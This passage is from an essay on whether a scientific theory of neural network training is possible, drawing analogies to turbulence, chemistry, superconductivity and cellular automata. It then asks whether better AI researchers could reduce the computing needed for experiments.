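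Critics of the paper make a more serious charge, that the theory reveals little about frontier language models. They say that it has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and that engineers who train the largest models have found little use for it. They accept muP as the main exception, but point out that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a very simple model. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary by the AI company where Simon works, counts muP as a success of theory that is already in use for production-scale language models. Both views of muP can be true, since the two-layer example above is enough to suggest the rule, but it took a theory to show which scalings were possible.

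Simon and colleagues agree that a full account of language models is a long way off, and defend "local theories" that each help with one part of training. They also don't expect learning mechanics to explain what a particular network has learned. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for meaningful components inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The critics reply that a theory with this gap would cover important parts of deep learning, but not the whole subject, even though the paper's title suggests it would.

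The last objection is that AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to do this suddenly and on its own, and expected human experts to remain involved. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, five months later, makes that reply less reassuring. But the agents that found the proof had a precisely stated problem and a program to check their answer. In deep learning, researchers still disagree about what a theory should predict, and testing a proposed law often means training more networks.

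## Which cases training resembles, and what follows for AI research

In all six cases researchers have the governing equation, but they ask different things of it and get stuck for different reasons:

| Case | Law known? | Usual question | Main difficulty | Cheapest adequate method | Calibrated on | Does measurement have the last word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons in molecules | Yes | Energies to within 1 kcal/mol | Exponential number of configurations | Density functional theory, or coupled cluster for smaller molecules | Measurements and more accurate calculations | Usually |
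| Strong nuclear force | Yes | Properties of particles | An integral over a billion variables | Lattice simulation | A few measured particle masses | Yes, where experiments can reach |
| Turbulent flow | Yes | Average lift and drag | Too many eddies; the closure problem | Averaged equations with a closure model | Measurements of simple flows | Yes, especially near a stall |
| Protein folding | Yes, but simulations use approximate forces | Final shape | A trillion time steps per millisecond | A trained network such as AlphaFold | About 170,000 measured structures | Yes |
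| Black hole mergers | Yes | Gravitational waves | Strong, nonlinear gravity | Interpolation between simulations | Thousands of simulations | Only on whether the law is right |
| Neural network training | Yes, engineers wrote it | Final loss, skills, best settings | Billions of interacting parameters; complex data | Small runs extrapolated with scaling laws | Smaller training runs | Yes, and the measurement is a training run |

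### No missing law at the lowest level

Training looks most like turbulence and, after that, chemistry. As in turbulence, the computation for a single run grows as a modest power of its size, and the averages are much steadier than the details. As in chemistry, researchers rely on a range of approximations fitted to earlier results, and none of them works everywhere. Nobody in these three fields is waiting for a better governing equation. Engineers already have the update rule for training, so there is no discovery like Einstein's in November 1915 left to make at that lowest level. They can invent a better rule, as Kingma and Ba did with Adam, but that creates a new system and leaves the consequences of the old one just as hard to predict.

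Engineers studying turbulence can use exact scale models if they match the Reynolds number, but a small neural network is never an exact scale model of a large one. Even with every setting adjusted correctly, the small network reaches a higher loss and lacks some of the large one's capabilities, so researchers have to extrapolate from it.

The computation needed for a single training run doesn't grow exponentially, as it does in the many-electron problem, but the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of design choices. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million possible networks. If the effects of the choices add up, engineers can find the best network with 21 runs, a baseline and one for each change. If pairs of choices also interact, they need 211. Both figures ignore random variation between runs. A theory that showed which choices interact could therefore make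 almost all of the runs unnecessary, even if it couldn't predict the result of any of them.

### A discovery one level up

Physicists made some of their greatest discoveries after they already knew the fundamental law. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that we can reduce everything to simple laws, but argued that this does not mean we can reconstruct the world from them. He wrote that each level of size and complexity requires new concepts.

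Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen tunnels through the base, turning the molecule inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips a tenth as often. Nobody has seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it stays left- or right-handed. The same equation covers all four molecules, but a chemist studying the sugar does better to treat its handedness as fixed and ignore tunnelling. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's behaviour from quantum mechanics without first picturing a pyramid.

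Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold metals, took longer. Anderson counted 30 years between the time when physicists had every law they needed and the time when they explained it. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957 with a theory in which vibrations of the atoms make electrons attract each other in pairs. The metal becomes superconducting below a temperature $T_c$ given by

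$$k_BT_c\approx1.13\,\hbar\omega\,e^{-1/\lambda}$$

where $\omega$ is a typical frequency of the vibrations, $\lambda$ is the strength of the attraction, and $k_B$ and $\hbar$ are constants of nature. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, raising it by 10 per cent raises the predicted temperature by 44 per cent, so the formula is a poor guide to a new metal. But the theory also says that breaking a pair takes an energy of $3.53\,k_BT_c$ in every metal where the attraction is weak, with no number to fit. The measured figure is about 3.5 for tin and about 4.3 for lead, where the attraction is strong. A successful theory of training might be similar. It could give exponents and ratios that many networks share, and still leave engineers to measure the loss of a new design.

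New predictions can follow quickly once such a theory exists. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student at Cambridge, calculated that a current should flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating layer, even with no voltage. Experimenters confirmed it within a year. Anderson thought that Josephson would probably not have found the effect without the new understanding of superconductivity. Josephson's prediction is the closest thing in these fields to Einstein's calculation for Mercury, but he derived it from a theory one level above the governing equation.

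*The theory of everything* (2009), a summary of Laughlin and Pines's *The Theory of Everything* (2000), explains that the Schrödinger equation and the law of electric attraction already form a theory of everything for everyday matter, but that supercomputers could solve them directly for only about ten particles. In *Mesoscopic Protection* (2000), Laughlin said that it is wrong to think of superconductivity as following deductively from the microscopic equations. He called such effects "protected", meaning they come from how matter organizes itself on a large scale and hardly depend on microscopic details.

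The case for effective laws doesn't require a claim as strong as Laughlin's. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer did start from electrons and vibrating atoms, although they had to guess the form of the answer. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* gives a more modest reading of Anderson, in which a system can obey a law that doesn't determine everything about it in a useful way. Some features of training seem insensitive to details. For example, repeated training runs of a language model differ in nearly every weight but reach almost the same loss.

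An effective law can be discovered before the law that underlies it. Simon and colleagues compare deep learning with the steam engine, which engineers built long before anyone had a theory of heat. In 1824, more than a century after the first commercial engines, Sadi Carnot showed that no engine working between two temperatures can exceed a certain efficiency. In modern terms the limit is $1-T_{\text{cold}}/T_{\text{hot}}$, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, it is one third, whatever the design. Carnot reached his result while still believing that heat was a fluid. Engineers could use it to see which improvements were not worth attempting, and a similar limit for neural networks would spare researchers some experiments.

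The theorists in these examples also relied on experiments. Physicists had been measuring superconductors since 1911, and the finding in 1950 that lighter isotopes of mercury superconduct at higher temperatures suggested that atomic vibrations were involved. Experiments continued to produce discoveries after the theory. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a new family of superconductors by testing ceramics, and physicists still don't agree on how those work.

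### Computational irreducibility

Some questions may have no effective law. Wolfram (1985) argued in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that this is normal. A shortcut has to use a more sophisticated computation than the system itself performs. But many simple systems can act as general-purpose computers, and a computer has no general way to find the outcome of its own run except by carrying it out. Wolfram called such a process computationally irreducible.

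His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once at every step, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are $2^8=256$ rules. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. A block of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end per step, and a block of width $w$ is $w-2t$ cells wide after $t$ steps. One subtraction is enough to find the state after a million steps, whereas under an irreducible rule it would take about a million steps of work.

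Wolfram proposed, without proof, that computationally irreducible processes are common in nature. A rule that can act as a general-purpose computer must have some starting states whose outcomes can't be predicted by a shortcut, but this doesn't show that typical questions about typical physical systems also lack shortcuts. Wolfram conceded in his last paragraph that some questions about irreducible systems may have simpler answers.

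In 2004 that concession got a test from Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a rule that the coarse cells would follow. If $f_A$ is the original rule, $f_B$ the coarse one and $C$ the operation that blurs the picture, they required that

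$$C\!\left(f_A^{\,Tt}\,a\right)=f_B^{\,t}\,C(a)$$

for every starting state $a$. Running the original for $Tt$ steps and then blurring it must give the same picture as blurring it first and running the coarse rule for $t$ steps.

Rule 146 is a good example because its fine pattern looks random. A cell becomes 1 if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes, counted a group as 1 only if all its cells were 1, and looked at every third step. The coarse cells then follow Rule 128 exactly, so we can predict when a large block of 1s will disappear without tracking the irregular pattern around it.

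They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some from every class of complexity. They could not tell whether the other 16, including the famously irregular Rule 30, have no coarse version or their computers were too slow to find one. Only Rule 110 was known to be irreducible in this family. Its one predictable coarse version is trivial, because it reflects only the fact that the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting state but never afterwards. Nobody had proved Rule 146 irreducible, and its coarse version isn't very informative either. In a random starting state, only one in 512 nine-cell stretches is all 1s on average, so the coarse picture soon consists almost entirely of 0s.

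Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that an irreducible system can have a part worth predicting. They imagined an automaton with one layer that follows Rule 110 and another that follows Rule 128. The whole automaton is irreducible, but anyone interested only in the second layer can predict it with the subtraction. A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, reports that several automata capable of general-purpose computation have coarse versions. So even if training were proved irreducible, its loss might still be predictable with little computation.

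Wolfram applied his idea to learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024). He built small arrays in which every position used one of two cellular automaton rules, changed one position at random, and kept the change if the result was no worse. In one test the aim was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. A person can construct a simple solution by using the second rule at one well-chosen position. The random search also succeeded, but usually with a complicated arrangement that Wolfram could explain only by saying that it happened to work. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are available, and does not expect a general science of it in the traditional sense.

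Wolfram allows one "loophole", which is that every irreducible system contains pockets where simple laws hold. He gives the smooth training curves of large networks as an example. His evidence is about how a trained system works inside, which Simon and colleagues leave mostly to mechanistic interpretability, and he assumes that the arrangements he found are irreducible. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Learning mechanics is meant to study the pockets Wolfram describes, and he says the open question is whether they contain anything people care about. Scaling laws show that the loss is in one of them, but for most skills nobody knows yet whether the same is true.

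### Differences that cut both ways

Chemists can't weaken the repulsion between electrons to make a molecule easier to calculate, but AI engineers can change a network to make its behaviour easier to predict, as muP does for the best learning rate. Structural engineers similarly keep the loads on a steel bridge well below the point where the metal bends permanently, so that the bending stays proportional to the load and a simple formula is enough. Simon and colleagues ask whether researchers could eventually eliminate all hyperparameters.

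Wolfram argues that a system simple enough to predict can't make full use of computation, so people have to choose between understanding a network and getting the best performance from it. The finding that good learning rates often lie close to the edge of divergence gives this some support. But muP gave both better losses and more predictable training, so predictability and performance don't always conflict.

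Redesign also makes results go out of date. Hylleraas's 1929 energy for helium is still right because helium hasn't changed. A scaling law fitted to one architecture and one collection of text may fail after the next improvement to either, so the faster researchers improve them, the more often they have to refit the law.

Researchers also often need to know only which of two methods is better, and finding out can take very little computing. Suppose that repeated runs of a small language model differ in loss by a standard deviation of 0.008, about the figure measured for a model with 300 million parameters. If the new method lowers the loss by 0.02, comparing one run of each method will identify the better one about 96 per cent of the time. If it lowers the loss by only 0.005, the same comparison will be right 67 per cent of the time, and reaching 96 per cent takes 16 runs of each.

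The harder problem is that the better method on a small model may be the worse one on a large model. Let $x$ be the computing used, as a multiple of a small test run, and suppose that two methods have avoidable losses proportional to

$$P=0.97\,x^{-0.05},\qquad Q=1.02\,x^{-0.06}$$

In the small test $Q$ is 5 per cent worse, and a researcher who stopped there would discard it. At about 150 times the computing the two are equal, and at 10,000 times $Q$ is 4 per cent better. In a second test at ten times the size, the gap would shrink to under 3 per cent, a strong hint that $Q$ would overtake at larger scales. Running both tests still takes far less computing than training two large models, but the comparison depends on the power laws continuing to hold.

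### Can intelligence find the shortcut?

One sceptical argument about future AI uses the band gap of a solid as its example. An AI can look up the Schrödinger equation, but its computing time is limited, so it must use an approximation, as physicists do. Suppose that a quick LDA calculation for 100 electrons takes a minute on 128 processor cores, that its time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and that the time for the more accurate GW method grows as the fourth power. If we ignore other differences between the methods, GW takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, about two years for 1,000 and about 19,000 years for 10,000. Even GW can get the band gap of a simple crystal wrong by several per cent.

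Sceptics dispute the usual reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a better approximation. They argue that mathematics determines the accuracy obtainable in a given time, however intelligent the AI is. A fast and accurate method for calculating band gaps may or may not exist, and nobody is entitled to assume that it does. They add that the difficulty of such problems varies by many orders of magnitude, so success with one is little evidence of success with another. A real piece of silicon also contains impurities that the equation leaves out, and nobody can predict its band gap exactly without measuring them.

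The best-known counterexample is AlphaFold. The older approximations for proteins were also crude, and the exact equations were just as intractable, yet a neural network learned a good method from the data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that critics ask less often than they used to how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a planet-sized computer.

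Sceptics can also fairly reply that AlphaFold had measured structures to learn from and only needs to handle proteins that evolution selected, while a chemist may want the band gap of any material. Protein folding can also be treated mostly classically, whereas a band gap depends directly on the quantum behaviour of many electrons.

Other replies are harder to dismiss. A particular case may be easy even when the general problem is hard, so someone who needs only the band gap of diamond may find a method that works for little else. Few physicists would bet that their successors will still use the GW approximation in a hundred years. An AI can also be useful without being perfect, just as a chess champion can win without playing perfectly.

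The physical cases give some support to each side. The standard model of FeMo-co looked intractable for years, until a better description of its electrons made it tractable. Equally able researchers have worked on the sign problem in dense nuclear matter for decades without solving it. The sceptics are right that we can't take a shortcut for granted, but their argument gives no reason to expect that today's methods are close to the limit.

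In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today. This holds for weather, but it applies less well to training, where researchers know the starting state exactly and want to predict the loss rather than individual weights.

Researchers could try to do for training what AlphaFold did for proteins, by training a network to predict the results of training runs. They can produce enormous numbers of small runs, but large runs are rare, companies keep many of the details private, and the designs change every year. The Protein Data Bank had none of these problems, since it contained large proteins as well as small ones and the chemistry never changed. A network trained mostly on small runs would have to extrapolate to large ones, as scaling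 laws do.

### Would better researchers need fewer experiments?

In the physical cases, better ideas greatly reduced the computing or measurement needed for each result, but rarely eliminated it. Boeing still tests wing designs in wind tunnels, but far fewer of them than it used to. If AI systems did most of the work of AI research, a company could add researchers much faster than it could add chips, so the speed of research would depend partly on whether better ideas could similarly reduce the computing needed for each result.

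AI companies spend a lot on experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about 5 billion dollars on computing for research and development in the previous year, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only a minority of it. Most of the rest went on experiments and other runs that the public never saw. This spending shows that companies value experiments highly, but not that experiments are irreplaceable, because a company with plenty of chips and few good researchers would also run many of them.

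Economists describe how far one resource can replace another with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $K$ is computing power and $L$ is the amount of research labour, a common formula for the rate of progress is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12K^{\rho}+\tfrac12L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Starting from $K=L=1$, making labour 100 times larger without adding chips makes progress about 30 times faster if $\sigma=2$. If $\sigma=0.5$, progress becomes slightly less than twice as fast, and no further increase in labour can raise it above twice its starting speed.

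Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model uses the total computing available for research and gives a $\sigma$ of about 2.6, which means that labour can replace computing quite easily. Their second model uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of the best current AI models. It gives a $\sigma$ near zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

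Four companies over ten years are too little data to decide between the two models. But the models differ on whether a small system is a reliable guide to a large one, which is also a central question in the physical cases. If effective laws found in small networks also hold in large ones, the first model is closer to the truth, and good researchers can make do with cheap experiments. If they don't, each new idea has to be tested near full size.

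Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues against the second model. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster than AI companies' total computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and he sees no sign that they did. The weak point of his argument is the measurement of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain and may depend on model size.

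Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the benefit of a new algorithm can depend on the amount of computing used. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the previous kind of network grows with the amount of computing. A researcher who tested transformers at a single small size would have seen only a fraction of their value.

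Yet Gundlach and colleagues found this out by training only small models. They trained them at several sizes, compared how fast the losses fell, and extrapolated, as in the example of $P$ and $Q$. Better researchers could have learned early on, from modest experiments, that the transformer was likely to perform best at scale. They would still have needed the experiments, because no theory at the time gave the two exponents.
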